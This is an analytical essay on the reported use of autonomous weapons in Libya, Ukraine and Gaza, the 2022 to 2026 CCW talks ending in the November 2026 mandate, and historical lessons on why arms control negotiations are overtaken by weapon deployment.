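The best-known claim that autonomous weapons were used comes from a panel of experts that monitored the UN arms embargo on Libya. Its March 2021 report covers the fighting of spring 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, as an example of an autonomous weapon. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

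In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 took the passage as a clear sign that weapons that urgently needed regulation were coming into use with no specific limits on them.

The panel described what the drones could do but did not report whether any Kargu-2 attacked without an operator, what such a drone hit or whether anybody died. "Remotely engaged" could even mean that a person steered the drone from a distance. The panel had to establish whether Turkey had broken the embargo by supplying the drone, so it did not need to determine who or what chose the target. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a reason to play down the story, though it had earlier advertised the drone's autonomy. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well established, but an autonomous attack there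 is only possible, and no public evidence shows that one killed anybody.

### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Jamming often cuts this link in the last few hundred metres of the flight, where vehicles and positions have their own jammers. Manufacturers responded by adding a small computer that recognises shapes in the camera image. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the computer keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link then fails, the drone completes the attack by itself.

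The evidence for this practice is strong. Companies on both sides advertise the equipment, soldiers describe using it, and in 2025 the American firm Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that year that such guidance raised the share of attacks that succeeded from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. A pilot using it might therefore need one or two drones for an attack that used to take several, so neither army is likely to give it up.

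In these attacks, a person chooses the target and the moment, and the computer only steers, as a homing missile does after launch. A harder case is a drone that flies to an area and looks for a target itself. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist magazine that its Scout drone had already carried out attacks without an operator on a small scale. The company said the drone was used against vehicles and could recognise dozens of types. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian drone called the V2U could find and choose targets with the help of AI.

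Neither source was neutral, since Saker was selling a product and the intelligence service was describing an enemy. Independent confirmation is also hard to get, because investigators who recover a wreck can show that its computer could recognise a tank, but not whether a pilot approved the attack. Attacks without a pilot's approval have probably happened, since both armies have the equipment and a strong reason to use it, but their number is unknown. The reported attacks are consistent with the experts' statement that nobody has confirmed an attack aimed directly at people, because the targets were vehicles, although vehicles usually have people inside.

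### Target selection in the Middle East

In the Middle East, armies have used AI mainly to suggest targets, which people approve before other weapons strike them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used a system called Lavender during the war in Gaza. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, often only to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were databases that helped analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

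The accounts came from several anonymous people with direct knowledge, and nobody outside the army has examined the system. The evidence of American use comes from a named official, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East. Moore told Bloomberg in February 2024 that algorithms had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes that month in Iraq and Syria, and said that people checked every suggestion.

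Neither system is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a person decides on each attack. But if the officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, a person approved every bombing while exercising hardly any judgement, so a rule on human control that required only a person's approval would have permitted them. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies armies are now deploying. Campaigners who say that killer robots have been used in Gaza appear to use the term in this broader sense.

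### What governments are buying

The United States has the clearest public record of purchases. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later the press reported deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and in October 2026 it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Stanciuc.

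These figures show that the Pentagon wants the technology, but not that it has bought many weapons that choose their own targets. Officials also use "autonomous" for vessels that navigate alone and drones that fly in formation. The Switchblade 600, one of the first weapons bought under Replicator, attacks a target that its operator has picked. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, revised in January 2023, does not prohibit weapons that select targets, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding.

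Russia and China disclose much less. Russia has fielded its Lancet attack drones in large numbers in Ukraine, and China has shown drone swarms at exhibitions and in exercises, but neither publishes what it allows its weapons to do autonomously.

### From elements to a rolling text, 2022 to 2026

The GGE met for ten days in 2022, according to the UN (2022), and for roughly as many in other years, for a total of about 50 days in five years. After the July 2022 session, the ICRC (2022) observed that more and more states supported binding rules and urged them to take steps towards negotiations.

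States that wanted a treaty then began to organise outside the group. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and an Ibero-American summit endorsed their communiqué in March. The ICRC also saw conferences in The Hague and Luxembourg that spring as signs of a desire for political action. At The Hague, the United States instead launched a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

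In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding instrument by 2026. That October he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to start negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Their deadline had no legal force, but it coincided with the CCW's next review conference.

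The CCW's parties answered in November 2023 by giving the group a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An element might be a description of the weapons or a rule on their use. The parties could agree on this because the wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. A Dutch diplomat called the wording "a carefully crafted formula" at a briefing recorded in the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

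Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, worked with what delegates called a rolling text, a draft he rewrote after each session to take account of objections. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 states took that view a year later. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025, two months after Brazil's statement, gave supporters little chance to act on this view. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will recorded, and delegates skipped the general debate.

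### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly took up the subject alongside the CCW. In autumn 2023, 164 states voted in committee for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria proposed with 43 co-sponsors, according to the ICRC. The resolution stressed that the world urgently needed to address the concerns these weapons raised. A second resolution, in December 2024, set up informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members, not only the CCW's parties.

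On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

The majority was overwhelming, but the resolution called only for an "instrument", which can be a voluntary text, so a state could vote in favour without accepting binding rules. It also sent the matter back to the CCW, where one of the five opponents could stop it.

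### The September 2026 report

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its elements describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack determines the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

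That exclusion removes two kinds of system already in use, drones that finish an attack on a target their pilot has marked and AI systems that suggest targets to officers. A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target remains covered. Armies would therefore keep the autonomy they now use most. Weapons already fielded may have shaped the exclusion, because few governments would have agreed to outlaw a guidance kit that both armies in Ukraine buy in bulk. But the exclusion also has a good legal reason, since the dispute was always about machines that choose what to attack, and states have long accepted missiles that home in on a chosen target.

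For the weapons it does cover, the report lists measures to help armies obey the law of war. Armies should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to switch off or disable the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Responsibility for using the weapons "cannot be transferred" to a machine, which repeats one of the guiding principles of 2019.

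In a working paper for the review conference, the ICRC objected that the group had only confirmed general principles and had agreed on no prohibitions or restrictions. It identified two missing bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the first would cover weapons whose operator cannot foresee the outcome of using force, whether because of their design or because of something that happens during use. The ICRC said that this ban had wide support but was left out of the final text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report heavily watered down and blamed Russia and the United States. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, but the ICRC's list of omissions supports the description.

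Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in August, a few days before that last session. Guterres warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. In a joint statement, the two called the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

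### Three timetables for the review conference

Governments came to Geneva with very different ideas about how long the next stage should last. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, proposed a draft mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol within one year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion first.

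The United States asked for five years. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that a non-binding text was best because governments could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
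| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's chair | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American point about ratification is fair, since the blinding laser protocol took nearly three years to enter into force. But if ratifications had gone quickly, Peru's protocol could have entered into force by the end of 2029, when the first version of the voluntary text would have come. A voluntary text is easier to revise than a protocol, but also easier to abandon.

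### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia objected to the agenda on the opening day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates had to hold the talks informally behind closed doors. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) was still reporting the obstruction on the last scheduled day.

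A clear majority had backed Peru's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". A new draft on Friday afternoon used the term "framework protocol". According to Løvold, nobody seemed able to explain it, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

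The majority gave way in steps during the night, from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then to the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, under the draft, the group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 on Saturday 21 November.

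According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States resisted binding rules, as Russia did. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an international instrument without insisting that it be a protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said that the countries in favour of rules softened their position because they feared going home with nothing.

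### The new mandate

The final document instructs the GGE to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will also consider whether that law needs further codification and development. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group will recommend a legal form for the instrument and say whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

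The mandate requires the group to write the instrument itself in two years, after a three-year mandate to list its elements. The conference endorsed the September elements as the starting point. It set the 2027 sessions for 1 to 5 March and 30 August to 3 September, at an estimated cost of $348,700, and added one full-time post to the convention's small support staff. It could not agree on the opening part of its final declaration, and it did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of such a conference.

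A government that opposes binding rules can try to stop them by objecting while the group drafts the text, when the group recommends a legal form, or when the parties decide in 2028. The parties could also respond with another mandate, as they have done repeatedly since 2016. The next review conference is not due until 2031.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). According to JURIST, Switzerland pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Switzerland had a reason to praise a compromise it hosted, but its praise is fair if the result is compared with the 2023 mandate.

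The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not produce "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Guterres had backed the ICRC's call for binding rules within a year before the conference. The conference fell short of that goal, and the end-of-2026 deadline will pass before negotiations even start. But the ICRC described the support that states had expressed for negotiations as a strong signal. At the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric asked governments to keep every weapon within the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

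Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots criticised a diluted mandate that delayed a ban on weapons aimed at people. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called the mandate "an empty agreement". That overstates the case, because a text drafted in 2027 could give governments a starting point for a separate treaty even if the CCW never adopts it.

### Whether use hardened positions

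Most of the governments that resisted in 2026 had already done so before these weapons reached the battlefield. Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States rejected negotiations on new law in April 2018, two years before the fighting in Libya that the UN panel described and almost four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's arguments also changed little. In November 2026 it again argued that existing law was enough, citing a 2024 paper on balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

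The evidence of a change is stronger for the United States, which supported the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 but opposed one in 2026. Military use could explain this, because the Pentagon had seen in Ukraine how well guided drones worked and was spending heavily on its own. But a new administration took office in January 2025, and it also voted against the annual resolution on cluster munitions, on which its predecessor had abstained. The two explanations are hard to separate, but the change of administration better accounts for the timing.

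Some governments moved towards rules while the weapons spread. France rejected negotiations in 2018 but proposed a partly binding document in 2026. Campaigners counted 30 states in favour of a ban in 2019. Midway through the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a far higher figure, but it included states that were merely open to negotiating such an instrument. News from Ukraine and Gaza probably strengthened the demand for rules among countries that do not have the weapons.

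The use of these weapons seems to have changed the content of the talks more than the positions of the states. The September elements protect the kind of autonomy that armies have come to depend on, and the ICRC's remaining demands concern weapons whose use nobody has confirmed. Banning those weapons would still take little away from armies today, but it will take away more if drones that search for their own targets become as common as drones that continue after losing their link.

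### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concluded on 21 November that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could hold their own conferences, as Norway and its partners did on cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to vote to open negotiations. No group of states had announced either step by the end of the conference.

The first argument for the General Assembly is that no single state can block a resolution there, and the October vote shows that opponents are few. All 193 UN members could take part, compared with the CCW's 128 parties. The Assembly could also consider uses outside war, such as policing and border control, which the CCW does not regulate. Another argument is that the CCW's parties last adopted a protocol in 2003. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention, according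 to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is an encouraging precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its text at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined seven years later, but the United States never ratified it and Russia never signed. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which also came from a General Assembly mandate, is less encouraging because no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

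Opponents of a move point to the states likely to stay out. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even a call for negotiations, and China abstained, so a treaty made by majority vote would probably not bind the armies that have most of the weapons. Japan, which does not intend to build fully autonomous lethal weapons, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules without legally binding provisions, and that every state with the relevant technology had to be involved. Its neighbours China, North Korea and Russia all declined to support the October resolution. The 日本時事新聞 report argues that a treaty without them would restrict Japan but not their weapons.

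The strength of this objection depends on what the CCW can still achieve. If it could produce a weak protocol that Russia and the United States would join, leaving would be a real loss. But in November neither would accept a mandate for one. The new mandate could at best produce a text whose legal form they can veto, so the loss from leaving is smaller than it looks. A treaty made elsewhere might also influence states that don't join it, though the evidence from cluster munitions suggests this influence weakens in a major war.

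A practical obstacle may matter more. The 163 states that voted in October asked the CCW to act and did not vote to replace it. Germany, France and Japan have signalled that they want the large military powers to take part. In 2006 the CCW refused to negotiate on cluster munitions, which gave Norway a clear grievance when it announced its own process the same day. In 2026 the CCW offered two more years and a text to draft, which gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. Supporters of a treaty would also need a state willing to lead the meetings and pay for them, as Norway did. Meanwhile, they could draft the prohibitions that the CCW left out and bring them to the General Assembly in the autumn of 2027, when the group will have finished its first year of work.

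## Which features made delay decisive

Governments banned blinding lasers 18 days after they began negotiating in 1995. By November 2026 they had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than twelve years without agreeing on a rule. The table gives the main dates for each weapon, counted from the start of the talks that led to the result shown.

| Weapon | Talks open | First test | First fielding or use | Agreement or present state | Fielding compared with opening | Length of talks |
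| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air bombing | May 1899 | Not known | 1849 from balloons, 1911 from aeroplanes | Five-year ban, July 1899 | Aeroplanes 12 years later | 10 weeks |
| Poison gas | May 1899 | Not known | April 1915 | Ban on gas shells, July 1899 | 16 years later | 10 weeks |
| Atomic bomb | June 1946 | July 1945 | August 1945 | Deadlock, Soviet test in August 1949 | 10 months earlier | 38 months |
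| MIRVs | November 1969 | August 1968 | June 1970 | May 1972, no limit on MIRVs | 7 months later | 30 months |
| Blinding lasers | September 1995 | Prototypes by 1991 | Never in large numbers | Ban on use, October 1995 | Not fielded | 18 days |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | Not known | Second World War | Ban among willing states, May 2008 | Over 60 years earlier | 15 months |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | Disputed | Claimed from 2020 | No rule, draft due in 2028 | About 6 years later | 12 years so far |

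When talks are said to have begun is partly a matter of choice. The laser ban took 22 years if counted from Sweden's first proposal in 1973. The MIRV talks opened 34 months after President Johnson proposed them, which is longer than the talks themselves lasted.

Armies had used cluster munitions since the Second World War, according to Ho (2014), in *Negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, so faster talks could not have prevented the first arsenals. For air bombing and gas, governments agreed on rules long before the weapons mattered, but the rules then expired or proved too narrow. Faster talks could have mattered for MIRVs, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. They could also have mattered for the atomic bomb, because the aim in 1946 was to prevent a second arsenal and the Soviet test came 38 months after Baruch presented his plan.

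### What governments could check

Two rivals who arm against each other often end up poorer and no safer, so an agreement to stop should suit both. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states seldom reach one, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect its forces. But inspectors also see things the agreement does not cover, such as the layout of a base or gaps in its defences.

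In their model, one state could build a weapon, while another watches and can respond by arming or attacking. An agreement without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states would lose between them if the agreement collapsed. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than after a collapse without it, and k is the cost of the work. The factor δ, slightly below one, makes next period's gains count for less than this period's. The left-hand side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the other state finds out, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

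Inspections raise τ, but beyond some point they also reveal enough to tempt the inspecting state into an attack or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating requires more than that, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman hold λ and τ constant, so their model has no closing window. The MIRV case suggests how to add one. Flight tests raised λ, because a country with a proven MIRV only had to fit it to its missiles. Testing was also the stage that outsiders could see, so completing it lowered τ for the work that remained. Each American test therefore increased the monitoring a ban would need, while the amount that satellites and radars could provide was falling.

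Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could observe without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Airliner factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so limits on aircraft or armies would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had learned of the shortage, it would have doubted Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

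Governments sometimes have good reason to fear inspectors. The CIA infiltrated the UN teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and reportedly used the inspections to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits to palaces and security offices. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

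Delay sometimes makes an agreement easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspections that the Soviet Union rejected. By 1972 the two powers could limit launchers without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet military and space programmes shared boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the long-range missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The eight years of delay thus helped make a limit on launchers possible, but the chance to ban MIRVs was disappearing over the same period.

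Anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from civilian spacecraft. In the 1960s American analysts could distinguish a scientific satellite from an armed one fairly easily, and the 1967 treaty against placing nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors. During the 1970s both powers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre up to a satellite and repair or wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States refused. Talks in 1978 and 1979 and two later rounds in the 1980s all failed. By then satellites also served armies, shipping companies and surveyors, so an inspector might have learned much more than whether a spacecraft carried a weapon. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be harder when weapons closely resemble civilian equipment and when inspections could expose other secrets.

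Of the weapons in the table, only MIRVs clearly had a window of this kind. Autonomy in a weapon is mostly software, and outsiders could not have checked it any better in 2014 than in 2026. The treaties on blinding lasers and cluster munitions work without routine inspections, but they are consistent with the theory. G was small for lasers because states expected little advantage from them, and most of the states that gave up cluster munitions did not fear one another.

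### The country ahead and the country behind

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and its first MIRV five years after. In both periods the United States wanted an agreement that preserved its lead, while the Soviet Union wanted time to catch up. Moscow refused a missile freeze in 1964, and in 1973 Brezhnev refused a MIRV freeze that would have left only the United States with MIRVs on land.

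Governments have openly treated arms control as a way to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and argues that policymakers usually pursue several at once, as Nixon did with the ABM Treaty. Watts found that powers dependent on existing weapons often tried to outlaw new ones that threatened them, and almost always failed. A medieval Church council banned the crossbow, probably to protect mounted nobles. Britain, which had the most to lose at sea, repeatedly tried and failed to ban the submarine in the twentieth century.

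Coe and Vaynman would object that a lead should not by itself prevent a deal. A government that believes in superiority should prefer to keep it at less expense, and could offer its rival concessions in return for accepting it. Kissinger tried this in 1974, when he offered to let the Soviet Union have more launchers if the United States could have more MIRVs. Brezhnev turned this down, and the Joint Chiefs wanted equal numbers of launchers. The Pentagon had already refused to give up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine, which might have been a better concession. Concessions that work in Coe and Vaynman's model can be hard to find in practice, because each government also has to persuade its own armed forces to give something up.

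Blinding lasers did not present this obstacle because in 1995 American and Chinese makers were both close to selling the weapon, and neither country had an arsenal the other needed to match. Several armies are now developing autonomous weapons at the same time, and they publish little about their progress. A government that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to accept a freeze than one that knows it is level.

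### Consensus, definitions and other disputes

The consensus rule cannot explain why governments agreed to ban blinding lasers but have so far failed to agree on autonomous weapons, because they used it for both. The rule does let one government block an agreement that the others want. In the CCW, a few governments blocked negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006, five years after the parties had set up an expert group on explosive remnants. After Norway moved the subject out of the CCW, the willing states agreed on a ban in 15 months. The rule delayed a ban among these states, but it probably did not change the position of Russia, China or the United States, which could also have refused to join a treaty adopted by majority vote.

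Disagreement over definitions has taken more time in the talks on autonomous weapons than in any other case. But after the expert group agreed by consensus on a description of the weapons in September 2026, Russia and the United States still opposed negotiating a binding rule in November. In the laser talks, delegates settled the disputed words "specifically designed" within the conference. *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention* (Hulme 2009) describes Britain as apparently trying until the last minute to keep both the M85 and the CRV-7 rocket outside the ban. The British government then decided to give up its stocks, and agreement on the text followed. In these cases governments usually settled the wording once they had decided what they were willing to give up.

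Disagreement over definitions did some harm of its own to the MIRV talks. American officials spent months in 1969 disputing whether the SS-9's warheads counted as MIRVs, while American tests continued. A broad enough test ban would have made the dispute unnecessary.

Disputes over other subjects also delayed the MIRV talks. The most serious delay followed the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, when the American MIRV was 22 months from service. The opening of the talks slipped by 15 months, partly because Nixon tried to trade arms control for help over Vietnam. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control as one tool in a wider strategy to prevent war and contain challenges to their dominance. If so, they were always likely to link it to other disputes.

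A political crisis does not always stop an arms agreement. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972 while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept SALT II from entering into force in 1980, but its terms were already complete, and both sides had fielded the weapons it covered. The 1968 crisis did more damage because a few months of testing could then change what an agreement could achieve.

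### Money, users and the lack of a halt

Watts lists six traits that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how much it disrupts existing power and how notorious it is with the public. He gives effectiveness the most weight. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who studied both successes and failures, reduce the question to two factors: desirability, which is a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it, and feasibility, which covers the social and political conditions for an agreement.

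Blinding lasers were good candidates for a ban by nearly all of these tests. Most important for timing, no infantry unit had trained with them, and the Pentagon had only one small contract to cancel. MIRVs were much harder to give up by 1970. Krepon writes on Arms Control Wonk that the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and that American officials had come to rely on MIRVs to counter them.

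Watts, however, calls the effect of deployment on regulation tenuous and says that widely fielded weapons resist prohibition but can still be banned. Landmines and cluster munitions were in service for decades before most states outlawed them. According to Hulme, an attempt to ban cluster munitions in the mid-1970s had only 13 sponsors, and its supporters had to wait about thirty years for a ban. Nearly all the states with the largest stocks of these weapons still refuse to join the bans. A late agreement is therefore possible among the states that need the weapon least, but it takes far longer to reach the others.

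A halt during talks would keep a weapon at the stage where an agreement can still work, but none of the powers with the most to give up accepted one for MIRVs or the atomic bomb. By early 2007, Hulme notes, nine governments, including Belgium, Norway and the Holy See, had unilaterally stopped using cluster munitions, but none was a major user. In 2001 the United States required submunitions made from 2005 to be 99 per cent reliable, but it kept its older stock for use and sale.

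Governments sometimes defend continuing a programme as a bargaining chip to trade away later. Krepon calls this a "risible excuse" in the case of MIRVs, because neither side traded them away during SALT. By his account, they became expendable only fifteen years later, under Reagan and Gorbachev. A programme also stops being useful as a bargaining chip if the government comes to depend on it, as Washington had by 1972, when officials cited the American lead in warheads to defend the agreement in Congress.

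The halt matters partly because governments' responses to it show what they want. A suspension of MIRV tests in April 1969 would have delayed the United States by some months, and either side could have detected a violation. The Joint Chiefs rejected it anyway. By contrast, the Pentagon had renounced blinding lasers before the Vienna conference opened.

### Fixed dates

The states that met in Oslo in February 2007 promised a treaty by the end of 2008 and agreed on its text seven months early. Hulme credits the timetable with keeping the negotiations on track. Ho adds that dividing the work among several conferences let governments commit when they were ready. France, Germany and Britain, which had at first resisted, endorsed the aim of a ban at the fourth meeting, in Wellington.

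Deadlines have worked much less well inside the CCW. Its review conferences of 2006, 2011, 2021 and 2026 all ended without a negotiating mandate on the disputed weapon, although the UN secretary-general and the ICRC had publicly set a 2026 deadline in 2023. An opponent content with no result can let a deadline pass. At Geneva in November it put more pressure on the supporters of a treaty than on its opponents.

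Talks on the laser ban had a fixed deadline and the same consensus rule, but by then the only declared opponent had changed its mind. The deadline still mattered, because the army could have fielded its lasers before the next conference. A deadline helps when the governments that could block a text prefer the likely agreement to none and would lose something by missing the deadline.

### Two illustrative calculations

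The MIRV dates show how much timing might have mattered. Neither of these calculations estimates what would really have happened.

If the talks had opened when Johnson proposed them, in January 1967, and had lasted 30 months, like SALT I, they would have ended in July 1969, eleven months before MIRVs entered service. But the first flight test would have come 19 months into the talks, and the United States would have completed about nine of its 28 planned Minuteman tests by the end. Nixon, who opposed a MIRV ban, would have been president for the last six months and would still have had to sign the agreement.

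The other calculation treats both events as random. It assumes that an agreement takes 30 months on average and fielding takes 7, and that the monthly chance of each stays constant however long the wait has been. The chance that agreement comes first is then the average wait for fielding divided by the sum of the two average waits, or 7 ÷ (7 + 30), which is about 19 per cent.

| Assumption | Average wait for agreement | Average wait for fielding | Chance that agreement comes first | The same, if the chance of willingness is one in four |
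| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT as it happened | 30 months | 7 months | 19% | 5% |
| Talks twice as fast | 15 months | 7 months | 32% | 8% |
| Fielding a year later | 30 months | 19 months | 39% | 10% |
| Talks open in January 1967 | 30 months | 41 months | 58% | 14% |

Starting the talks early improves the odds most. Delaying the weapon by a year helps more than halving the length of the talks, which is an argument for a halt. The last column adds the possibility that one of the governments would not accept a limit at any date. If there is only one chance in four that both are willing, no timetable can raise the odds above 25 per cent.

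The assumption of a constant monthly chance overstates how likely the talks are to finish first, because governments rarely conclude a treaty in their first months of bargaining, while an air force usually has a delivery schedule. If delivery were firmly scheduled for 7 months out and talks nearly always lasted about 30 months, the chance of reaching agreement first would be close to zero. The two events are also not independent, since supporters of a ban may hurry as fielding approaches and opponents may stall until the weapon is in service.

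### Whether unwillingness caused the delay

Most of the cases are failures, because talks that finish in time leave little to explain. This makes delay look more harmful than it is. Many governments have put off talks on a weapon that then fell short of its makers' expectations, and nobody counts these as overtaken negotiations. Governments also reached agreements quickly on Antarctica and the sea floor, where they had little wish to deploy anything.

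Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods and with different kinds of weapon, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how much was at stake in those races, but not that the same obstacle stopped agreements elsewhere. A theory built on the arms races that happened can also miss rivals who never started one. Scharre and Lamberth guard better against this problem by comparing successes with failures, though whether governments later banned a weapon may influence judgements about how horrible it seems.

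Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of eight possible causes. Nearly all the causes were present in the MIRV talks, so removing any one of them might have made no difference. The cases influenced each other too. Campaigners against cluster munitions copied the landmine campaign, and campaigners against autonomous weapons copied both. Three of the seven weapons were discussed under the same convention, by many of the same governments.

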